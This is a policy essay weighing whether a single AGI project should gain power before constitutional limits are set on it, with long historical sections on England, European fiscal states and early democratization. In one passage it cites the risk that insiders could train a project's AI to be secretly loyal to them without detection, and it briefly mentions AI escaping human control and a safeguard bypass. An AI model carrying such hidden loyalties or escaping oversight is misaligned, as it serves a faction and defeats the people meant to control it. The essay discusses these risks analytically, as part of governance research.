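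Forethought does not predict that this will happen. Whether it does depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how far the project can get without outside suppliers. Other countries could also threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, unless they received a copy of the model.

Forethought thinks this possibility, if serious, strengthens the case for certain features of the project. A government should lead it, because company boards were not designed to wield political power. A coalition of democracies would be better than one country, since the others could resist if one member became authoritarian. Members should have fixed votes, weighted by size, because otherwise a country could gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition should share in the benefits and receive credible assurances that it will respect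 their sovereignty.

The arrangement should also be explicitly temporary. Forethought's model is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation whose members agreed at the start to renegotiate its structure after a set number of years. People could design the permanent government later, when they had thought about it for longer and had AGI to help.

Forethought's proposal comes closest to "consolidate first, constrain later", but it differs in two important ways. Members would have votes and a charter from the start, and only the permanent constitution would be delayed. Forethought also has a different reason for waiting than Huntington. It worries that people now know too little to write a good constitution for a world with advanced AI, which is little reason to leave the project without limits in the meantime.

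The plan's weak point is the renegotiation. Forethought says that if the project gave power back to others, it would do so by choice. Setting a renegotiation date in a charter can't change this unless somebody outside the board, or a dissenting member within it, is strong enough to insist on it. Before the project starts, the plan therefore has to settle how to make an interim charter binding. Forethought describes its recommendations as "weakly held" and does not claim that they would be best all things considered.

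| | Must power come before limits? | Would early limits do harm? | Will the holder accept limits later? | Is control of AI like state power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Control may have to precede the danger | No, and the design should include safeguards | Takes no position | Discusses state power itself |
| Aschenbrenner | The state and its limits already exist | Regulation would be too slow in a crisis | Relies on existing limits | Yes, especially command of nuclear weapons |
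| Forethought | Power and a temporary charter should come together | A permanent constitution written now would be worse | Wants a binding date for renegotiation | Yes, if AI advances fast enough |

### From expert regulators to a single project

A weak version of the argument is only that governments need expertise and legal powers before they can regulate AI. A regulator can't stop the release of a dangerous model if nobody on its staff knows how to test one, or if the company can refuse to hand it over. Vikram Khanna takes roughly this position in *Who should own AI?* (2026), arguing that the state should be the referee rather than the main player.

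American policy in 2026 shows why the weak version is appealing. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review, 2026) reports that an executive order in June created a voluntary 30-day process for officials to examine AI models before release, but required no licence. The government had no settled procedure when it temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, over a suspected way around its safeguards. White House officials, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and AI companies seem to have improvised one. A capable regulator would have helped, and setting one up would not have required merging the companies or suspending the courts.

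In the strong version of the argument, a single project controls the most advanced AI and people settle its limits later. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) came close to this, proposing one international facility with a monopoly on advanced AI and a ban on developing it anywhere else. The reasoning was that a model might become dangerous during training, so inspectors who waited for the finished model could arrive too late. But the monopoly was meant to make oversight possible, with constant supervision and ways to abort a training run, rather than to postpone it.

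American proposals have placed more weight on speed. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes that call and warns that a careless project might do more damage to national security than the status quo. Based on interviews with experts, it proposes seven safety features. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also urges speed, arguing that China is already racing, but asks for controls like those on nuclear weapons so that no person or group could use the technology unchecked. Even people who plan for a single project often want some of the limits in place from the start.

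Calls to nationalise AI companies multiplied in 2026, but many concern who should get the money. The R Street Institute reported in June that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of each large AI company, and that Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares. Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker defended government stakes in major companies for their civic benefits in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026). A government that owned half of each company would share in the profits, but the companies could still compete, so government ownership need not consolidate control of AI.

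Other proposals would transfer control. Khanna reports that the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in May for nationalising parts of the industry. In August, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposed turning the two companies into national laboratories under congressional oversight, with local or regional utilities running the computers. The proposal applies only if the companies fail in the financial markets.

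In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should seize AI companies without waiting for a market failure, and pay the owners nothing. It would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government emergency powers over industry. He calls this a question of sovereignty that "the people must win". His argument is about who should rule, and he gives no reason to free the new controller from courts or voters.

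The Cairo Review judged in June that the United States was not close to formal nationalisation. It expected the government to take control in stages, first demanding information, then attaching conditions to the release of models, and then drawing the companies into classified work. Officials would seriously consider a takeover only if those steps failed or a crisis intervened. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. If Aschenbrenner's forecast comes true, it will probably happen through many small decisions, and nobody may ever decide that the state's power is complete and that it is time to limit it.

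### The case for haste

People who want to move quickly have serious reasons. Some AI models can already do harm that would be difficult to reverse. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software, because the model was very good at finding weaknesses that attackers could exploit. If a later model made it easy to design a plague, a government that had put off building any means of control might have no time to start.

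Competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. A company that spends six months on safety tests may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Bostrom notes that the leader in a race to superintelligence might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. A single project would have no domestic rival, so it could stop without being overtaken at home.

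Legislatures are slow. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, but the policy framework that the White House issued in March 2026 focused on overriding state rules. Treaties can take even longer. The Cold War superpowers achieved only limited nuclear disarmament after decades of effort, although both knew that a war could destroy them. If AI changes in months and agreements take years, waiting for a carefully balanced system of control could mean having no public control when it is needed.

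This is a strong argument for building public capacity soon, but a much weaker one for postponing limits on that capacity, because limits are often not what causes the delay. Aschenbrenner's own examples support this. In March 2020, within a few weeks of taking Covid seriously, Congress voted under the ordinary constitution to spend more than 10 percent of national income. The American atomic programme started slowly because officials did not take it seriously, not because the courts or Congress held it up. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and in 1941 an American committee ignored for months a British report that a bomb was inevitable.

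Legislatures are slow, which also counts against the plan to constrain later. If Congress needs years to agree on rules for several competing companies, it will hardly be quicker to impose them on a single project that has the best AI in the world and influence with the president.

### Hadshar and Davidson on a single Western project

The most careful comparison of a single AGI project with several is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They concluded that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They were very unsure of this, but thought no one should be very confident of the opposite.

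They accept that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much, since teams inside one project can race too and regulators might restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have reason to examine one another's systems and expose faults.

Pooling Western computers might widen the American lead over China and leave more time for a pause. But China might respond by centralising its own work, trying harder to steal model weights or blockading Taiwan. The leaders of a project founded to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop when a pause was most needed.

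Whether a single project would be more secure is uncertain for similar reasons. It would need fewer separate security systems, and the government would help protect it. However, spies would try harder to infiltrate it, and a big enough project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined.

The effect on power is easier to predict. With no Western rivals, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, partly because a president can work more closely with one project than with many. All this would make a coup easier. A few insiders might train the AI to be secretly loyal to them, with nobody outside able to detect it.

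Good design could reduce these dangers. The project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, publish its risk assessments, and accept a ban on political lobbying. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that such rules would be a matter of policy, which a project can reverse, whereas a company with competitors has to offer useful products to survive. They had seen no plan that came close to being robust enough, and they ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances. The same question applies to any proposal that relies on the holder of such power accepting limits later.

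Hadshar and Davidson also list ways they could be wrong. The government might be unable to protect several projects from spies, regulation might fail to slow the race between companies, or China might be unable to speed up. Their conclusion also depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control altogether. They put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent. Someone who put it at 50 percent, and thought a single project would greatly reduce it, could accept everything they say about power and still want to centralise.

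Some people who dislike centralisation support it because they think it is inevitable and would rather it happened early and well. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, a second project can still be profitable. The government can protect national security through contracts with several companies. It could also require the leading company to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best model, which would limit how far ahead it could get.

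They think the choice between one project and several matters less than how well either is designed. A single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, and share models nearly as good as its best with competing companies. Or several projects could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Either way, the limits would apply from the day the work began.

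## Must power exist before it is limited? The European record

Parliament created the Bank of England in 1694 to manage the government's loans. As North and Weingast (1989) explain in *Constitutions and Commitment*, a study of how English rulers came to keep their promises, the new Bank could not lend the Crown money without Parliament's consent. That rule had no effect until the Bank existed, but Parliament could write it before the Bank became powerful.

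The first premise of the AI argument, that power must exist before anyone can limit it, is also trivially true. It supports "consolidate first, constrain later" only if power must go unlimited for a while before limits can take hold. England is a good test of this because it limited its rulers earlier than most large European countries and still built one of the world's strongest states.

### The king's courts and Magna Carta

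English kings were strong before they had a parliament. Henry II (1154–1189) greatly extended the royal courts, where landholders took disputes about who owned or inherited an estate. The barons held their land from the king, so he was their landlord as well as their judge. He could charge them fees, and confiscate their estates if they failed in their duties.

Henry's son John pushed these powers very hard. The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis (2015) reports in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* that, adjusted for inflation, John raised more than six times as much money in his seventeen-year reign as an earlier king had raised in thirty years. The barons put up with this until John lost a war in France. In 1215 they rebelled and made him agree to Magna Carta.

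Most of Magna Carta's 63 articles concerned courts, property and administration. Only two dealt with taxation, and later versions left both out. No article called for a parliament. John's successors often ignored the articles that remained, and by 1400 Parliament had asked kings to reconfirm the charter forty times. In Boucoyannis's view, these requests show that kings were still strong enough to keep collecting taxes in return for promises they then broke.

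So far the story fits the state-first argument fairly well. The barons had royal power to limit because Henry had built it. But John accepted limits only because he had lost a war, and his successors could ignore them when they felt stronger.

### Attendance as a duty

Boucoyannis thinks attendance at the English Parliament began as a duty to the king, so the usual account of parliaments gets its origins wrong. In that account, parliaments grew out of bargains in which subjects granted kings money for wars in return for rights. In England, a baron who stayed away from the king's court marked himself as a rebel. Counties and towns had to send representatives and pay their expenses, which for a knight could be double the daily wage for military service.

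The king also required these representatives to have full power to bind the people who sent them. The idea came from Roman law, under which a client could authorise an agent to act for him in court. This suited the king because if a knight agreed to a tax at Westminster, his county could not refuse to pay it on the grounds that he had exceeded his instructions.

In *Kings as Judges*, Boucoyannis (2021) attributes Parliament's regular meetings to its role in justice. Taxes alone would not have kept it meeting, because the wars they funded were irregular. *Medieval Institutions*, her summary of the book, attributes at most a third of meetings before 1350 to taxation, and only 15 percent in the two decades before 1295, when Parliament took roughly its lasting form. Parliament was also a high court that received petitions, and people always had grievances. Nobles who met regularly on such business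 found it easier to act together against the king.

Other countries had assemblies too, and some included ordinary townspeople earlier than England's did. The Cortes, the assembly of Castile and León, had representatives from 130 towns in 1295. But the Castilian king generally could not tax his nobles or make them answer to his courts, so the nobles, who were best able to resist him, had little reason to care about the assembly. Many communities on the Continent also told their delegates to consult them before agreeing to anything. That was more democratic than the English practice, but it made the assemblies less useful to kings, and most of these assemblies never became central to government.

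English kings had what Boucoyannis calls "power over the most powerful". She finds that before Parliament emerged, English kings could raise two to three times as much in taxes as French kings. From a dataset of 317 nobles, she estimates that the Crown had by then confiscated land from at least 44 percent for breaking their obligations.

Boucoyannis makes a good case that a feeble king could not have produced the English Parliament, though she treats royal strength as necessary but not sufficient. The strength she describes is mostly what Mann called infrastructural power. The king could get a baron to turn up, pay and obey a judgment. Because he did this through courts, the barons gained rules they could hold him to.

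### Lending to a king who would not repay

In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. When the year was up, he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan. He then paid them nothing for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and repaid the loan in 1628.

England already had rules against this behaviour. The courts had ruled in 1601 that the Crown's monopoly grants were illegal, and in 1624 Parliament banned the sale of monopolies over existing trades. James and his son Charles I got round such rules by issuing proclamations and dismissing judges who ruled against them. They also had Star Chamber, a royal court that could sometimes reverse judgments against the Crown.

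A king who doesn't repay his debts will find it hard to borrow again, but North and Weingast think concern for his reputation often fails to keep him honest, because a ruler's patience varies. A king who may lose a war, and his throne with it, cares more about this year's money than about a loan he might want in ten years. He is most likely to break his word in an emergency, when he most needs people to trust it.

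This is an example of a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to trust because its maker will later have both the power and a reason to break it. In principle, a ruler can solve it by behaving well for long enough. North and Weingast say this has happened very rarely, and that rulers mostly keep such promises when someone can stop them from breaking their word.

England took most of a century to arrange that. Parliament defeated Charles I in a civil war, and he was beheaded in 1649, but attempts to govern without a king failed and the Stuarts returned in 1660. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than a million pounds of debt. In the 1680s the Crown rewrote the charters of many towns to shut its opponents out of politics. Those towns elected 104 members of Parliament, only one of them from the Whigs, the main opposition party. James II then turned on his own supporters, and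 in 1688 they joined the Whigs in replacing him with his daughter Mary and her husband, William of Orange.

### The settlement of 1688

William and Mary took the throne on Parliament's terms. Only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it soon gained the right to check how the government spent them. The Crown could no longer dismiss judges for unwelcome rulings. Parliament represented the wealthy, so a king who wanted to default on his debts now needed the consent of people much like his creditors.

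William had good reasons to keep to the arrangement, because Parliament funded his major war against France and he knew what had happened to James. Parliament could not simply adopt the Crown's old habits either, because spending needed a proposal from the Crown and the courts were independent of both.

Lenders also got more specific protection. Parliament assigned a new tax to each long-term loan to cover the interest. If the government stopped paying the Bank of England, the Bank would have to stop paying out, and the government would lose the use of its latest loan. Investors took a third of the Bank's shares on the first day and the rest within a fortnight, though its founders had expected them to sell slowly.

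North and Weingast's figures for spending and debt show how much changed:

| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 |
| 1750 | 7.2 | 78.0 |

Prices hardly changed over the period as a whole, so inflation does not explain the increase. The debt grew from 2 or 3 percent of a year's national income in 1688 to about 100 percent by 1720. Meanwhile, the interest rate the government paid fell from 14 percent on a long-term loan in 1693 to 8 percent on one in 1698 and 3 percent by the 1730s.

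The government borrowed far more than before, at a lower interest rate. If it had merely wanted more money, the rate should have risen, so North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to see it as a much safer borrower. The Crown had gained access to their money by giving up the power to cheat them, and North and Weingast believe that England could not have beaten France without that access.

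### Doubts about 1688

North and Weingast's argument is very influential, but historians have found several problems with it. The most obvious is that the government was fighting France after 1688, and perhaps any government would have spent and borrowed more to do so. That would explain why it wanted the money but not why people were willing to lend it. Yet after five years of parliamentary control lenders were still not very confident. They charged 14 percent, when the Crown had paid between 6 and 30 percent on small short-term loans before the revolution. They may have needed to see the new system work, or the return of peace and the growth of banking may have produced some of the effects that North and Weingast attribute to the constitution.

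Other historians say the important changes came earlier. Gregory Clark argues that property in England had been secure since about 1600, and Patrick O'Brien dates the main constitutional and administrative reforms to the 1640s. People had lent Charles II over a million pounds before he stopped paying, a sum James I could hardly have borrowed.

Hough and Grier, in *England*, criticize North and Weingast for ignoring the causes of the revolution, and point to an alliance between merchants and the navy that had been growing since 1600. If that alliance was strong enough to change the constitution, it might have improved the government's credit even without the constitutional change.

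Boucoyannis adds that English kings were unusually good at collecting taxes centuries before Parliament controlled them, so the state's fiscal strength cannot all date from 1688. North and Weingast admit that nobody can prove what would have happened had the Stuarts won, but they argue that England would probably have got rich more slowly.

These objections leave it uncertain how much of the borrowing the settlement caused. But they give little support to the idea that limits weaken a state, since the English government did become much stronger after it accepted limits. Those limits protected wealthy men, and most people still could not vote, so 1688 is evidence about the rule of law and accountability to an elite, and much weaker evidence about democracy.

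### Revenue in eleven countries

The economist Mark Dincecco (2009), in *Fiscal Centralization, Limited Government, and Public Revenues in Europe, 1650–1913*, looked for the same pattern in eleven countries. He counted a government as centralized once it taxed the whole country at uniform rates. He counted it as limited once parliament had a constitutional right to control the budget every year, provided that the right lasted at least twenty years. These are his dates for the six countries with the fullest records:

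| Country | Uniform national taxes | Lasting parliamentary control of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| England | 1066 | 1688 |
| France | 1790 | 1870 |
| Netherlands | 1806 | 1572–1795, and again from 1848 |
| Prussia | 1806 | 1848 |
| Spain | 1844 | 1876 |
| Austria-Hungary | 1848 | 1867 |

The dates are good evidence for the historical version of the state-first argument. Except in the Netherlands, uniform taxes came first, and parliaments gained control of the budget decades later. But on the Continent, centralization was often carried out by revolutionaries or followed conquest or defeat by France, so most of these countries were not following a plan to build the state first and limit it later.

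The revenue figures support the argument less well. Governments that were neither centralized nor limited collected an average of 2.4 grams of gold per person a year. Those that were centralized but not limited averaged 7.7 grams, and those that were both averaged 12.6. Part of the difference arose because Europe was growing richer, so Dincecco adjusted for urban growth, wars, civil conflict and the supply of gold.

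After those adjustments, Dincecco estimated that centralization alone raised revenue by 22 to 25 percent, and that centralization and limits together raised it by 62 to 65 percent. These percentages understate his results because he read them directly from the coefficients of a logarithmic model. Converted properly, his estimates are about 25 to 28 percent and 86 to 92 percent.

The Netherlands is the only country in the study that had limits on government power before it had uniform taxes. Under the Dutch Republic, each of seven provinces ran its own tax system, yet the federal government still collected 5 to 7 more grams of gold per person than the French monarchy did in the eighteenth century. Reformers introduced uniform taxes in 1806, while France controlled the country. After Napoleon's fall, the Dutch got a king, Willem I, with almost absolute power over spending.

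Willem's government collected 2 to 6 grams less per person than the Republic had. He spent heavily on the army, infrastructure and the monarchy, ran the debt up to more than twice the country's annual output, and hid the state of the accounts. When the truth came out in 1839, parliament rejected his budget and he gave up the throne. War and French rule had badly damaged the Dutch economy, so the fall in revenue was not entirely Willem's fault. Even so, the Dutch government gained central power, lost its old limits and collected less revenue.

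Figures like these cannot prove that parliaments caused the higher revenue. Wealth from trade may make it easier for a country to have both a parliament and a healthy treasury. A government can also collect a lot of tax and still serve people badly. Dincecco concludes that centralization was as essential as limits, because a king who had to bargain with each province could not raise much money, however trustworthy he was. This supports building state capacity, but not leaving it unlimited.

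### Limits before the modern state

Dincecco sets a high standard for limited government, by which France was absolutist until 1870. Yet he also describes how French kings before the Revolution had to negotiate taxes with one local body after another. A king could therefore be constrained even without a parliament that controlled his budget.

Jørgen Møller (2015), in *The Medieval Roots of Democracy*, argues that both sides in the sequencing debate misread European history when they agree that states came centuries before accountability. Large-scale state-building began only with the military revolution of the sixteenth century, when war required much bigger armies and therefore more taxes and officials. By then, Møller says, strong institutions for restraining rulers were already part of European government.

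In *Exploring the medieval roots of democracy and state building in Europe*, Møller argues that these medieval institutions helped state-builders. Most scholars have thought that state-builders had to remove them, or that they made no difference to the quality of the bureaucracy. Møller's first reason is that assemblies, towns and nobles made it harder to rule by command, so kings had to work through institutions, relying more on infrastructural power and less on despotic power. His second is that kings could build on what the institutions already had. Towns that had governed themselves for centuries had local offices, and professional bodies could supply educated men to staff new ones.

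Russia faced similar military pressure to build a modern army but lacked this inheritance. Peter the Great set up new central institutions, but power remained with networks of patrons and clients around the tsar, and these networks constantly undermined the institutions. Russia also had little local self-government through which orders could reach the provinces. Even a ruler with no limits on his power could create offices and then have great trouble making them work.

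The comparison with Russia is useful because most earlier studies looked only at differences within Western and Central Europe, where every country had a medieval inheritance. Researchers who compare only those countries will notice the privileges and tax exemptions that obstructed kings but miss the help that the inheritance gave all of them. But Russia also differed from the West in religion, geography and much else, so one contrast cannot establish the cause. Prussia is also an awkward case for Møller, since its rulers built an excellent bureaucracy while giving its assemblies little say.

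Møller argues that ordinary Europeans had an easier time winning the vote because parliaments already existed and they could demand seats in them. He does not claim that medieval Europe was democratic. Its assemblies served a small elite, and ordinary people won the vote only in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, after much pressure from below.

Boucoyannis and Møller disagree most directly about child kings. Møller and two colleagues found that parliaments met more often when the ruler was a child, which suggests that parliaments flourished when kings were weak. Boucoyannis replies that a parliament may meet often because it cannot agree on anything, and that Henry III's childhood would have had no lasting effect without the courts that strong kings built before and after it.

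But they mostly discuss different centuries. Boucoyannis explains how a parliament got started in the thirteenth century, and Møller explains what happened when kings began building modern states three hundred years later. In England, strong kings could have produced a parliament that then helped later governments become even stronger.

### Law from the Church

Even Henry II's power had limits. He wanted his courts to punish clergy who committed crimes, but Thomas Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury, refused to allow it. Four of Henry's knights murdered Becket in 1170, and the scandal forced Henry to do public penance and largely drop the demand.

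This fits Fukuyama's own account of Europe, in which religious law bound rulers before modern states existed. In *Transitions to the Rule of Law* (2010), he describes Western Europe as exceptional because law was institutionalised earlier and to a greater degree there than in other societies governed by law. The Catholic Church had its own courts, property and officials, and a king could not abolish it.

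European parliaments also took some of their practices from the Church. Møller, in *The Ecclesiastical Roots of Representation and Consent*, traces political representation and rule by consent to the Church after the reforms of the eleventh century, and argues that kingdoms adopted these practices in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. Senior clergy who did not want to make the costly and dangerous journey to a church council could send an agent with full powers to act for them. English kings later required their counties to send the same kind of agent.

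The Church did not reliably protect liberty. When King John asked the pope to release him from Magna Carta in 1215, the pope annulled it within weeks. Popes restrained kings when doing so served the Church, and they were able to because they did not owe their position to kings.

### Which version of "the state comes first" survives

The logical version of the sequencing argument holds, but it gives no reason to wait before limiting power. The historical version is only partly right. England had effective royal government before it had a parliament, and states all over Western Europe collected taxes long before most people could vote. But Europe had no initial period of unlimited power. Over more than seven centuries, English kings and their subjects alternately added to the state's power and to the limits on it.

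The causal version of the sequencing argument needs evidence that a country governs itself better if it delays limits on power. Boucoyannis argues that strong government helped produce limits, while North and Weingast argue that limits helped produce strong government. Both may be right, and neither finding implies that England would have done better if it had restrained its kings later.

Boucoyannis's work supports a strong AI regulator more than a single AI project. The kings she studies could make the greatest landowners in the country attend parliament, pay taxes and obey the courts. A government with similar power over AI companies could make them submit their models for testing.

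The record gives much less support for letting one body become supreme and limiting it afterwards. England could constrain its kings later because they were still weak enough to be defeated. The barons who confronted King John had castles and armed followers, and Charles I had no standing army when his opponents rose against him. North and Weingast think he would probably have won with a standing army like those of the French and Spanish kings, and that England might then have developed as France and Spain did.

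## Does early democracy weaken the state?

England's government grew stronger after Parliament took control of its money, but the men in Parliament were few and mostly rich. The second premise of the AI argument, that early limits stop power from forming or spoil it, faces a harder test in countries where everybody could vote before the government could reliably collect taxes or run schools. Many poor countries became democracies in this way in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when elected governments replaced dictatorships in much of the world. Some of the new democracies did badly, and political scientists began to argue about whether they had held elections too soon.

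### The 2007 exchange

In *How Democracies Emerge*, Carothers (2007) attacked the "sequencing fallacy", answering several writers who had lost faith in quick elections. Fareed Zakaria had complained of "illiberal democracy", in which elected leaders from Peru to Kazakhstan restricted rights and abused their power. The political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued that democratizing countries are more prone to conflict than stable autocracies. The law professor Amy Chua warned that introducing elections and free markets together could lead to ethnic conflict in countries where a minority dominates the economy.

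Carothers's main objection to building courts and ministries before holding elections was that it leaves the building to autocrats, who have good reasons not to do it. A judge who applies the law equally may free the president's opponent, or order the president's brother to give back a stolen factory. A civil service with authority of its own may refuse improper orders. Carothers also argued that a wish for economic growth does little to change an autocrat's mind, because an economy can grow without much progress towards the rule of law.

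Elected leaders bully judges too, and Carothers accepted that some parts of democratization make the rule of law harder to establish. But he saw no built-in conflict between it and the rule of law. A party that expects to lose office one day has a reason to want fair courts when it does.

He thought that to hold elections, a country needs a monopoly of force and a government that can do a few basic things, since otherwise a militia can seize the ballot boxes. But he thought it could hold them without a well-functioning state, meaning one whose institutions are capable, efficient and impartial. The United States did not have such a state when it voted in 1828.

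Carothers proposed gradualism instead, which means introducing political competition in small steps, starting now. Under a dictatorship, foreign supporters of democracy might press the government to tolerate independent newspapers and associations, and to hold local elections. In countries that already hold flawed elections, they would try to make them more competitive. He expected gradualism to be harder in a poor country, or one with deep ethnic divisions, undemocratic neighbours, a single source of wealth such as oil, or little experience of competing parties, but he thought none of these ruled it out. He thought some countries could go straight to free elections, and in others he saw no movement for gradualism to build on.

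Gradualism is slow, but it puts some limits on the ruler in the meantime. A critical newspaper and an elected town council, for example, place some constraint on a dictator who still holds most of the power.

Mansfield and Snyder (2007), in *The Sequencing "Fallacy"*, replied that the first steps from dictatorship towards elections are especially likely to bring civil or international war. Countries that already had a functioning bureaucracy and the beginnings of a legal system had often democratized peacefully, so Mansfield and Snyder wanted those institutions to come before mass elections "whenever possible". A politician who can't improve the schools because he has no working ministry can still win votes by blaming a neighbouring people. Mansfield and Snyder feared that illiberal movements mobilised this way would last and could block democracy for a long time. In a debate at the Carnegie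 Endowment, Snyder suggested that the United States and other outsiders give elections less priority.

This is a serious worry, because a war can destroy in a year what officials took decades to build. But it depends on comparing early democracy with stable autocracy, which is often not an available option. Dictators tend to consider elections when their hold on power is slipping, and a crumbling dictatorship can fall into civil war without holding any. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, Carothers (2007) complained in *The Debate on “Sequencing”* that Mansfield and Snyder mischaracterized his analysis and did not answer his point about autocrats. All three wanted some kind of state in place before national elections, but they disagreed about how much of one and about who would build the rest.

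Fukuyama largely agreed with Carothers but had a different reservation. *Liberalism versus State-Building* argued that state-building begins with a coherent nation, whose people accept that they belong together. Creating one has usually meant moving borders or populations, seldom without violence. Africa has a norm against such changes, which Fukuyama thinks has contributed to the weakness of its states. If he is right, some countries lack a coherent nation, and neither delaying democracy nor reforming gradually will create one.

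In *The Vain Hope for “Correct” Timing*, the political scientist Berman (2007) was much less worried about countries holding elections too early. Western Europe's democracies emerged after false starts and failed reforms. France, for example, founded its first republic in 1792 but did not have a lasting one until the 1870s. Berman argues that these failures were part of the process because they discredited the old rulers and institutions.

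Failures are easier to see as useful in countries that eventually succeeded. Germans who lived through the collapse of the Weimar Republic might not have seen it as useful. Learning from failure also requires another attempt. A country that slides into civil war may not get one for decades, and people might never get one if they lost control of a superintelligence.

### Land registers and tax evasion

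*State First, Then Democracy* (D'Arcy and Nistotskaya 2015; later version in *Governance*, 2017) gives the most detailed account of how early elections might weaken a state. It starts from the problem of free riding. Most people want roads and clinics, but each would rather others paid. A government can solve this if it can see who has paid and punish those who haven't, which D'Arcy and Nistotskaya call credible enforcement.

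Few people willingly let the state monitor them, so according to the sequencing argument, rulers gained the power to do it by overriding their subjects, often violently. An elected government has to respect voters' wishes, and where tax evasion is easy, many voters want to keep evading. The tax office stays weak, and people who see their neighbours cheating cheat too. The country gets stuck with roughly the state it had when it democratized. If the tax office was already strong, elections help it, because people have less reason to resist paying when they know that everyone pays and that the government can't simply steal the money.

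Greece is their European example of the trap. In a survey about ten years before the country's financial crisis, 35 percent of Greeks thought their compatriots were cheating on taxes, the highest share in Europe. In Kenya, only about 2 percent of the population were registered taxpayers at the end of 2007. Sweden, by contrast, had 80 percent of its economically active population on the tax rolls by 1920, after almost four centuries of royal officials listing farms and households.

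To test the idea, D'Arcy and Nistotskaya looked at cadasters, official registers of who owns each piece of land. They gave each country up to one point for every year it had a cadaster before becoming democratic. A mapped register covering most of the country earned the full point, while a written list covering only part of it earned a quarter. Sweden and Finland scored highest, with 335 points. Greece had 37, and Benin, Mongolia and Senegal had none.

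The sample consisted of 78 countries that had been democracies for at least ten years, though individual results rest on between 26 and 66 of them. D'Arcy and Nistotskaya allowed for how democratic each country was and for how long, how advanced its economy was and, in most tests, its population. Countries with better historical registers still had better governments. For each standard deviation, a usual measure of how widely scores are spread, the differences were:

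| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Quality of public services, 10-point scale | 0.55 points better |
| Freedom from corruption, 10-point scale | 0.43 points better |
| International school tests (PISA), where scores average about 500 | 11 points higher |
| Infant mortality | About 13 percent lower |

These improvements are modest but useful, and they appeared across many other measures. They are good evidence that having built a capable state long ago helps.

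The calculations are much weaker evidence for putting off elections. They hold the length of democracy constant, so in effect they compare countries that have been democratic for equally long but began surveying their land at different times. A country that delayed elections would gain years of land records but lose years of democracy, and in the same data, countries with a longer experience of democracy also tend to have less corruption.

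The published figures allow a rough comparison of democracy and land mapping. Each extra year of democracy goes with an improvement of about 0.02 points on the corruption scale. The land-register scores that D'Arcy and Nistotskaya mention are so far apart that a standard deviation must be at least 45 points, so an extra year of complete land maps goes with an improvement of less than 0.01. On these numbers, a country that delayed elections for a year to continue mapping would end up slightly more corrupt. The school test results point the same way. These correlations do not favour delaying elections, though nobody should use them to set an election date.

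The sample also favors the state-first argument because it leaves out dictatorships that built excellent registers and stayed dictatorships, which is one possible result of building the state first. Because the scoring stops when democracy begins, it cannot show whether a country that votes first and surveys its land afterwards does any worse. The trap is a plausible theory, but this test does not directly examine it.

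D'Arcy and Nistotskaya call their argument "analytical, rather than normative" and accept that democracy's value may outweigh its effect on state-building.

Their mechanism has a fairly close counterpart in AI policy. A company can dislike safety inspectors for much the same reason a landowner dislikes surveyors, and may have enough influence over politicians to keep the inspectorate small. That is a good reason to protect inspectors from the companies they inspect, but not from courts and auditors, who gain nothing when an inspection fails.

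### Comparing weak states with weak states

Fukuyama uses "Denmark" as shorthand for a rich, stable and well-governed democracy. Denmark itself built its state before it democratized, and then became wealthier. Greece democratized early and had a weak state. The comparison might suggest that Greece should have waited to democratize.

*One Road to Riches?* (Gjerløw, Knutsen and colleagues, 2021) examines the evidence behind such conclusions and finds it poor. *Democracy Works, Even in Weak States* (Gjerløw, Knutsen and Wig, 2022) explains that the prosperous European countries in these comparisons had many advantages besides the order of their reforms. A poor country with a weak state also can't choose to start from Denmark's position. It can only choose between elections and dictatorship, with the same weak state either way.

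Suppose that economies grew at these invented yearly rates:

| | Weak state | Capable state |
|---|---|---|
| **Autocracy** | 1% | 3% |
| **Democracy** | 2% | 4% |

A country with a weak state grows by 2 percent as a democracy and 1 percent as an autocracy, so elections make it better off, even though it remains far behind Denmark. The democracy with a capable state grows by 4 percent, but the difference in state capacity explains that two-point gap, since autocracies have the same gap. Comparing only the two democracies could mislead someone into thinking that democracy doesn't suit weak states.

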